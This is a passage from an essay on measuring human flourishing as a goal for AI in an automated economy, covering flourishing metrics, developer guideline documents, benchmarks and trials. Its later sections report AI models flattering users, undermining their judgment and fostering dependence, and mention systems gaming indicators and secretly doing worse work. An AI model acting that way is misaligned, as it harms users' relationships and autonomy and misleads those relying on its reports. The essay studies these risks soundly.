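A list avoids this problem by naming the goods directly. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses a definition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which flourishing is "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". Researchers often list health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. If *x*ⱼ is how much of good *j* a person has and *m*ⱼ is the minimum, a policy qualifies only if

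*x*ⱼ ≥ *m*ⱼ for every good *j*.

The system then picks the qualifying policy with the highest average.

An invented example shows how much difference the minimums can make. Suppose AI has replaced a group of workers, and two policies would each pay them their old wage for life. Under the first, an AI system also chooses their activities and arranges their social lives. Under the second, they organize their own days, and the system gives advice when asked. The table shows how a typical person would score out of 10.

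| | Mood | Purpose | Status | Agency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed life | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Self-run life | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | |

The managed life has the higher average. It fails the rule with minimums, because an agency score of 2 is too low however pleasant the days are. A softer rule could subtract a penalty of *λ* for each point below a minimum. The managed life would then score 6.0 − 2*λ*, so the self-run life would score higher whenever *λ* is above 0.25.

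The result depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. With a minimum of 2 for agency, the managed life would qualify and win. The average is no more neutral, since dropping mood from the list would put the self-run life ahead, 5.3 to 5.0.

The research on non-workers supports scoring each part of flourishing separately, because the parts often don't change together. Swedish lottery winners, for example, became more satisfied with their lives but not clearly happier. Surveys can't settle whether a pleasant mood makes up for a lack of agency, because that is a value judgment.

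If a list's minimums were based on what workers have, many retirees would fall short on activity and social contact, although most are content. A system that enforced those minimums might fill their weeks with clubs they don't want to join. It might also schedule half an hour of conversation a day for everyone and count this as friendship, improving the indicator while neglecting friendship itself. Some people can't reach every minimum. If a person has severe depression that no treatment relieves, a strict minimum for mood would rule out every policy, including the ones that help them most.

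### Ruan's vectors, floors and vetoes

Ruan proposes a detailed list of this kind for an economy transformed by AI. He defines the value of an AI project as how much it changes people's lasting capability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Evaluators would report a separate result for each of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would also report changes in agency, who gains and loses, and how uncertain the results are.

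Ruan argues that some of these goods can't compensate for one another below a threshold, so more entertainment can't make up for coercion or the loss of basic health. The proposal has four kinds of floor:

- Basic floors cover health, material security and protection from severe isolation or distress.
- Agency floors cover freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, a way out and the right to appeal to a human.
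- Distributional floors stop small gains for many people from hiding severe harm to a few.
- Planetary floors cover natural systems that money can't replace.

Institutions could enforce the floors with bans, vetoes, steep penalties or a rule that meeting the floors takes priority over other gains. Above the floors, decision-makers could combine the results into one score for a particular decision, as long as they disclosed the weights.

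The distributional floor matters because people respond so differently to losing work. Suppose a policy raises life satisfaction by 1 point for 80 people and lowers it by 3 points for the other 20. The average change is

(80 × 1 − 20 × 3) / 100 = +0.2,

so a system that maximized the average would adopt it.

To show why the vector should cover more than the software, Ruan imagines two firms that install identical AI agents and halve the hours of work needed per unit of output. One quickly dismisses staff and leaves most of the gains to shareholders. The other shares profits, shortens the working week and lets workers help redesign their jobs. The firms would score about equally on productivity but differ on nearly every dimension of the vector. Nobody has yet tested whether evaluators could measure these dimensions well enough to compare real firms.

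The floors would be hard to apply. Ruan gives no numbers for them and says setting them requires democratic and professional justification. Under the proposal, a positive total score also can't justify a project that "pushes anyone below" basic standards. Taken literally, this would block nearly every large reform, because almost all of them make life much worse for someone. People already below the floor would then stay there. The six dimensions also leave out status, so it has no floor, although it showed the largest gap between employed and unemployed people in Paul and colleagues' data.

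Ruan accepts that people will game the indicators if they become targets, and advises against using the theory as the only reward for an AI model. Developers would instead combine fixed limits that protect safety and rights with separate indicators, independent monitoring and human control over the weights. The proposal is therefore more useful as a way for people to judge how AI systems have affected their lives than as a target for those systems to maximize.

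### Real options

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which asks what people are really able to do and be. Consider two women who both stay at home and spend their days in the same way. One could take a job tomorrow and the other couldn't, so the first has a capability that the second lacks. In its simplest form, the target is

*C* = the number of worthwhile lives a person could actually lead.

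The word "worthwhile" makes the formula depend partly on value judgments. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) points out that the ability to become a hitman shouldn't count. Nussbaum goes further and lists central capabilities, all of which a person needs for a life worthy of human dignity. Her version is also a list with minimums, but they apply to opportunities.

This solves the problem with retirees. A retired man who sees few people meets the minimum for social contact if he could easily see more. The approach also handles adaptive preferences better than *P* does, because the woman who stops hoping for a job doesn't gain an option when she does.

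Some evidence suggests that options matter even when people don't use them. The option of claiming a pension may be one reason unemployed European men became less depressed when they reached the early retirement age. But options don't guarantee that people will do well, since people may not use them. It is also hard to tell which options are real, as the case of Scripter's trucker shows.

A system that counted options could meet this target by offering people 10,000 video games. It might also discourage them from marrying, having children or spending 20 years mastering a craft, because each of these rules out other options. More choice can also make people worse off. *31 Laws of Fun*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns that people dwell on what they didn't choose, and that a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it, even to people who refuse the easy way. A woman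 training to climb a mountain might feel this if a drone could carry her to the top at any moment.

### Leaving people something to do

None of these targets directly measures whether people's actions make a difference, the concern behind Danaher's severance problem. He also describes an agency problem, which Marinescu summarizes as losing the chance to contribute something of value to others or to exercise one's virtues. The managed life in the example might score 7 for purpose because the system keeps people feeling useful, even if nothing depends on them.

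Reserving some activities for humans would help only partly. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) explains that people would still be replaceable, even if a rule stopped machines from replacing them. This is less worrying in sport and chess. Danaher has suggested game-like virtual worlds as a new source of achievement. An abstract on the blog Ethical Psychology rejects this idea but argues that life without paid work can still be meaningful enough in other ways.

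Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, a series of essays he finished in 2009, asks what a good future would leave for people to do. In *Free to Optimize*, an AI predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts. It wants you to have at least $1 million, so it gives you the missing $250. You seem to have earned almost all of the money yourself. But if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given you the whole million. The difference your effort made is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it:

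$1,000,000 − $1,000,000 = $0.

Now suppose that the AI gives you $1 million whatever you do, and you earn $999,750 on top. Then your effort makes a difference of

$1,999,750 − $1,000,000 = $999,750.

The second AI is far more generous, yet it leaves you more control over your future. A basic income works like the second AI, because people keep it whatever they earn. A benefit that tops people up to a fixed income works like the first for anyone earning less than that, because it falls by a dollar for every dollar they earn. Danaher (2017), in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?*, sets aside how to distribute the gains from automation to ask what people will do with their lives. Yudkowsky's example suggests that the two questions are connected, because how people get their money affects whether their efforts make a difference.

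The example also shows a danger in lists with minimums. A system could enforce them by adjusting each person's life, for instance by quietly finding readers for a novelist whose sense of purpose had dropped below 4. The novelist would then reach the minimum however badly they wrote. Yudkowsky's solution is for AI to improve the rules of the world and then leave individual lives alone. The rules would be stable and simple enough for people to learn and use, as they do with gravity. A guaranteed income suits this approach because it is a rule everyone can understand, but people facing illness or despair may need help that depends on their circumstances.

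Effort isn't always worth preserving, either. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky says that someone who has spent 20 years looking for a cure for cancer should accept one if it is offered, because the patients matter more than the project. He would keep challenges for activities worth doing for their own sake. By this reasoning, an AI system that could feed everyone shouldn't leave people hungry so that food bank volunteers still feel needed. This limits how far AI developers should go to protect collective purpose, since many of the most useful things people do for each other are useful only because someone is in trouble.

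*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* favors AI that works as a tool under the user's control over AI that acts on its own. Such tools would prevent the managed life, but they wouldn't solve the severance problem. A program that only answers questions could still make a doctor's judgment redundant if its diagnoses were always better.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, takes this to its limit with a "post-instrumental" world, where human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, explains that Bostrom treats the loss of jobs as the easier problem, which a culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation could largely solve. The harder problem comes when even exercise and study are unnecessary, because tiny robots can keep people fit while they sleep and AI can edit knowledge into their brains. Bostrom thinks such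 lives could still contain great beauty and pleasure, along with challenges that AI designs for people.

Whether lives in Bostrom's utopia could be meaningful depends on what meaning requires. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which would be impossible there. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. This disagreement affects what belongs on a list of goods. If the list included a minimum for contributing to the world, no policy could meet it in Bostrom's utopia, but a minimum for appreciation would be easy to meet. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Evidence from retirees can't settle what meaning requires, because retirees still live in a world where people are needed.

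### Jobs, their functions or the choice to work

These targets suggest different answers to what AI developers and governments should protect when machines can do most jobs. Protecting jobs is the easiest to measure and would preserve workers' power to strike. But a system that maximized employment could hold back useful machines or create millions of pointless jobs. Jobs can also survive but get worse. Danaher, in *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, thinks this is the more likely danger, and Gans's translator is an example of how it could happen.

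Another approach is to protect the benefits that jobs provide. Ruan argues that automation is good when it removes harmful or unwanted work and replaces the benefits of that work with something better. Every large automation programme would have to report its effects on employment, income, health, time use, relationships, skills and meaning. This fits the evidence from retirees, who mostly do well without a job but need an income and some standing. The risk is that planners will insist on replacing functions of work that people don't miss. For example, the evidence that everyone needs a timetable is too weak to justify setting one for everyone.

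The remaining possibility is to protect the choice to work, which suits both the majority who would leave their jobs for a secure income and the minority who wouldn't. Chan and colleagues similarly recommend a range of options, from hobbies and volunteering to state-provided jobs, so that people can get the benefits of work in the way they prefer.

A right to work doesn't create anything useful to do, though, and the freedom not to work is worth less to people if their neighbours despise them for using it. People may also choose badly if they overlook what a job gives them besides pay, which is a good reason to make the choice reversible. Someone who could take a year off with pay and then return would learn whether they missed the work itself. Employers could offer this now, while the jobs still exist.

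## What developers' documents and tests ask of AI models

Large AI developers use long prose documents to describe what their models should aim for. These documents give no formula for flourishing. The models learn from the documents or from training based on them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each published or rewrote one in 2026.

Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in January and uses it in training Claude, its family of AI models. The document says Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user" as well as to what the user wants right now. Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just supply it, but a user who has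 said they want to become a better programmer needs different help. If someone comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to.

The constitution also protects users' right to run their own lives. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then fix it the user's way. The passage on wellbeing mentions work only as a source of stress, in the example of a programmer whose boss will fire them if the code doesn't run. Askell and Carlsmith hope that Claude will help cure diseases and end poverty as an "active participant" and not just a tool. Claude's success would be welcome, but it would add to Danaher's severance problem.

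On 29 October, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is built around faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these five values is specifically about work or purpose, but human agency comes close. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

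OpenAI is warier than Anthropic of guessing what is good for people. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage about the risk of paternalism when a model "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal. It doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom.

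Suppose a former translator asks a model to translate her grandmother's letters into English from a language she used to translate for a living. She might have enjoyed doing it herself. Anthropic's standard encourages Claude to consider whether she would endorse handing the work over, while OpenAI's lets a model suggest that she might enjoy it but leaves the decision to her. Both models should probably translate the letters, since she asked and hasn't said she wants to do the work. The standards differ more in a difficult case, where a model has strong evidence that someone is acting against their own long-term interests. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

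Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is mainly about a different kind of control. It aims to keep superintelligent AI under meaningful human control. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company published the draft on 14 September to set boundaries for the models it builds itself. The 37-page code should guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Anthropic similarly puts human oversight first for now, above even Claude's ethics. Oversight matters a great deal for safety, but people who can switch off a system may still be unable to manage without it.

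All three documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report of a Reuters story. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude.

### Positive Alignment and paternalism

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, want developers to treat flourishing as a technical target. They compare today's AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about treating mental illness before it paid much attention to what makes a life go well. A model can avoid every forbidden answer and still flatter people or waste their time. Developers then fix these faults one by one, often after the harm is done.

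Proponents of positive alignment compare a model's possible behaviour to a landscape with valleys, called attractors, into which it tends to settle. Safety training keeps the model out of the bad valleys but leaves a wide plain of behaviour that is merely safe. Positive alignment would add good valleys, such as a settled tendency to help people towards goals they have chosen. The main prediction is that a model trained towards good behaviour would be less inclined to flatter people in the first place. This still needs testing.

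Laukkonen and colleagues propose methods for each stage of building a model. Developers could include more training text that shows wise and constructive help. In later training, they could have the model criticize its own answers against written principles that include virtues as well as prohibitions. They could also test for benefits as well as harms, and collect values from many communities. The researchers don't claim that these methods are a full solution.

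The obvious objection is paternalism. A company could build its own idea of a good life into a model, push millions of people towards it and present this as kindness. A model trained to protect people's sense of purpose might keep urging a contented retiree to volunteer. Laukkonen and colleagues take this seriously, and reply that users and communities must choose their own aims. In their view, a system that holds people to their longer-term goals guides them with their consent if they chose it and could have chosen one that simply follows instructions.

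The reply works well for a person who has thought about what they want. If a student asks an AI tutor to withhold answers until she has tried each problem, doing so isn't paternalistic. But on a bad evening she may ask for the answer anyway. If she can cancel the rule at once, it gives her little protection, and if she can't, the system is enforcing her earlier wish over her current one. A waiting period she set herself, perhaps ten minutes, would be a reasonable compromise.

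Most people probably won't write down their aims, though, so they will get the developer's default. Every default, including completing each task in full, affects what people learn and practise, even if the developer never meant it to. Developers are still responsible for this effect if they decline to think about flourishing, but they can make the default visible and easy to change.

Letting users set their own aims answers the paternalism objection for a personal assistant, but it does much less for people at work, where automation would first take tasks away from them. An employer usually chooses the system, and the employee has to use it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect the right of operators, the businesses that build on it, to make reasonable product decisions without giving reasons. That is sensible for a firm selling a recipe app, but an employer could also use an AI system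 to take over the most interesting half of a job without the person who does that job having any say.

### Scoring answers and measuring lives

Researchers have begun to score models on flourishing. The 2025 benchmark *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* put 1,229 questions to 28 language models, covering seven areas that included relationships, health, money, meaning and faith. Other models acted as judges. The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, which punishes a weak area more than an ordinary average does. With scores of 90 and 40 in two areas, the ordinary average is 65, while the geometric mean is

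√(90 × 40) = 60.

The best model scored 72 out of 100 on the benchmark, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting limitation is that the benchmark grades answers without tracking what happens to the people who read them. A model could get full marks for its advice on living with purpose and still write a novel for a user who might have found purpose in writing it.

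OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests of how models handle emotional reliance and mental distress. With help from more than 170 mental health experts, the company reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. This is a relative reduction, so if 10% of responses had been inadequate before, 2% to 3.5% would still be inadequate. Better responses to people who are becoming dependent are worth having, but the figure doesn't measure whether users became less dependent.

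Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, would measure people's lives instead. They want to combine validated survey questions with records of behaviour and official data, then calculate a "return on flourishing", modelled on the return on an investment. Leaving out risks and alternative uses of the money, which they would also count, the idea is

return = (flourishing with the system − flourishing without it) / cost.

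Suppose that people's average score rises from 6.0 to 6.3 in the year after they get an AI tutor costing $200, while the average for similar people without the tutor rises from 6.0 to 6.2. The gain attributable to the tutor is 0.1 points, or 0.5 points per $1,000. A survey of only the tutor's users would have shown a gain of 0.3 points, three times the tutor's actual effect.

Any such ratio can favour trivial things. A $1 app that adds 0.01 points would score 10 points per $1,000, twenty times as much as the tutor, although buying the app a thousand times wouldn't add 10 points to anyone's life. Ruan and colleagues haven't calibrated their weights or tried the method in the field, and they call for pilots before anyone uses it for important decisions.

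### Trials of chatbot use

There is still little evidence about what AI use does to people's lives. In a trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. As Ruan and colleagues point out, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

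The evidence on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, is stronger because researchers randomly assigned people to more or less sycophantic models. In experiments with about 1,600 people, Cheng and colleagues found that talking to a sycophantic model about a personal conflict made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), described by Ruan and colleagues, people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and were more likely to go back to the chatbot.

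If people prefer the models that make them worse at getting along with others, a developer that trains on users' ratings will tend to produce more such models. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) suggests a similar risk. The company analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude was undermining people's own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but the potential for this harm seemed to be growing. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time. The study couldn't track what users did afterwards.

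Dependence also leaves people exposed to decisions a company makes for other reasons. Ruan and colleagues retell a New York Times story about a woman in love with ChatGPT. It lost its memories of her every 30,000 words, about once a week, and she grieved each time as though after a breakup. She relied on an arrangement she couldn't control, as someone living on a spouse's income does.

These trials cover companionship and flattery. They don't test what happens to people who gradually hand over to AI the tasks that gave them skill or a sense of purpose. For people without jobs, losing that skill or purpose is the more likely harm.

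### What a conversation can't protect

Ruan lists skill, status and bargaining power among the things work provides. A model can help with skill by letting a learner attempt a proof before it explains the answer. It can also hold back when someone wants to make a worthwhile effort themselves, encourage a lonely user to ring their sister, and lay out options without steering the choice. Developers can train for all of this because it happens within a conversation.

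Income is different, since a chatbot can't replace lost wages by being tactful. Status depends on what other people think. A model can tell an unemployed man that he is as valuable as anyone with a job, but his neighbours may still treat him as a failure. Restraint by one model won't preserve jobs either. If an accounting firm's AI left half the books to the staff so that they kept their skills, a rival could automate everything and charge less.

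The loss of bargaining power may be the hardest to repair. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system seized power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, much like a government funded by oil. People would still have votes and laws, but the owners of AI systems could use their wealth to change the laws and shape public opinion. The new laws might then speed up the replacement of people.

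This argument is about incentives, but other things also influence how states behave. Retirees do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Alaskans used their votes to resist a smaller oil dividend. But both groups live in countries that still need most adults to work, so their success is only weak evidence of what votes could achieve if nobody had the power to strike.

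Anthropic has tried to train Claude to be a safeguard against illegitimate seizures of power. Askell and Carlsmith note that people who seize power this way have usually needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials. They want Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people would have. This could help if the training works, but citizens would then depend on a company's training methods for a check on power that they used to provide themselves by refusing to cooperate.

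### A sample clause and a test

For the losses that a model can prevent, a developer could add a clause such as this one:

> Help people do what they want to do themselves. If someone has said they want to learn, make or decide something, leave that part to them and help with the rest. If you can't tell whether they want the result or want to do it themselves, and the difference seems to matter to them, ask once. If they want the result, provide it in full. Don't secretly do worse work to keep someone busy, and never leave an urgent need unmet so that someone can feel useful.

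Suppose a laid-off engineer is writing a family history and has said she wants to write it herself. When she asks for help with the third chapter, the model checks her dates and suggests a better order, but leaves the writing to her. If she gets fed up and asks for a finished chapter, the model writes it.

The clause depends on what people have said because many, like most retirees, may be content to do less. This caution means it won't help people who haven't noticed what they are losing. An optional monthly question about whether they want to take back any tasks might catch some of these losses without much nagging.

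Testing the clause takes two steps, and the first needs no human participants. A tester writes 200 requests in two versions each. In one version, the user wants to do the central part themselves, and in the other, they just want it done. The model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. A model that always does everything, or one that always coaches, would get half of the individual answers right but pass no pairs. In some conversations, the user should also change their mind halfway, because the model should follow the latest clear instruction.

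The second step is a trial with people who say they want to keep a particular skill, such as writing or programming. Researchers would randomly assign 1,200 of them to use a model with the clause, to use the same model without it, or to practise the skill without AI. After three months, everyone would do a task unaided, and assessors who didn't know which group each person was in would mark it. With 400 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between any two groups. Researchers should also record how satisfied people were, how much time they spent with others, and how many switched the clause off. If people with the clause did no better unaided, or most of them switched it off, the developer should rewrite it or drop it.
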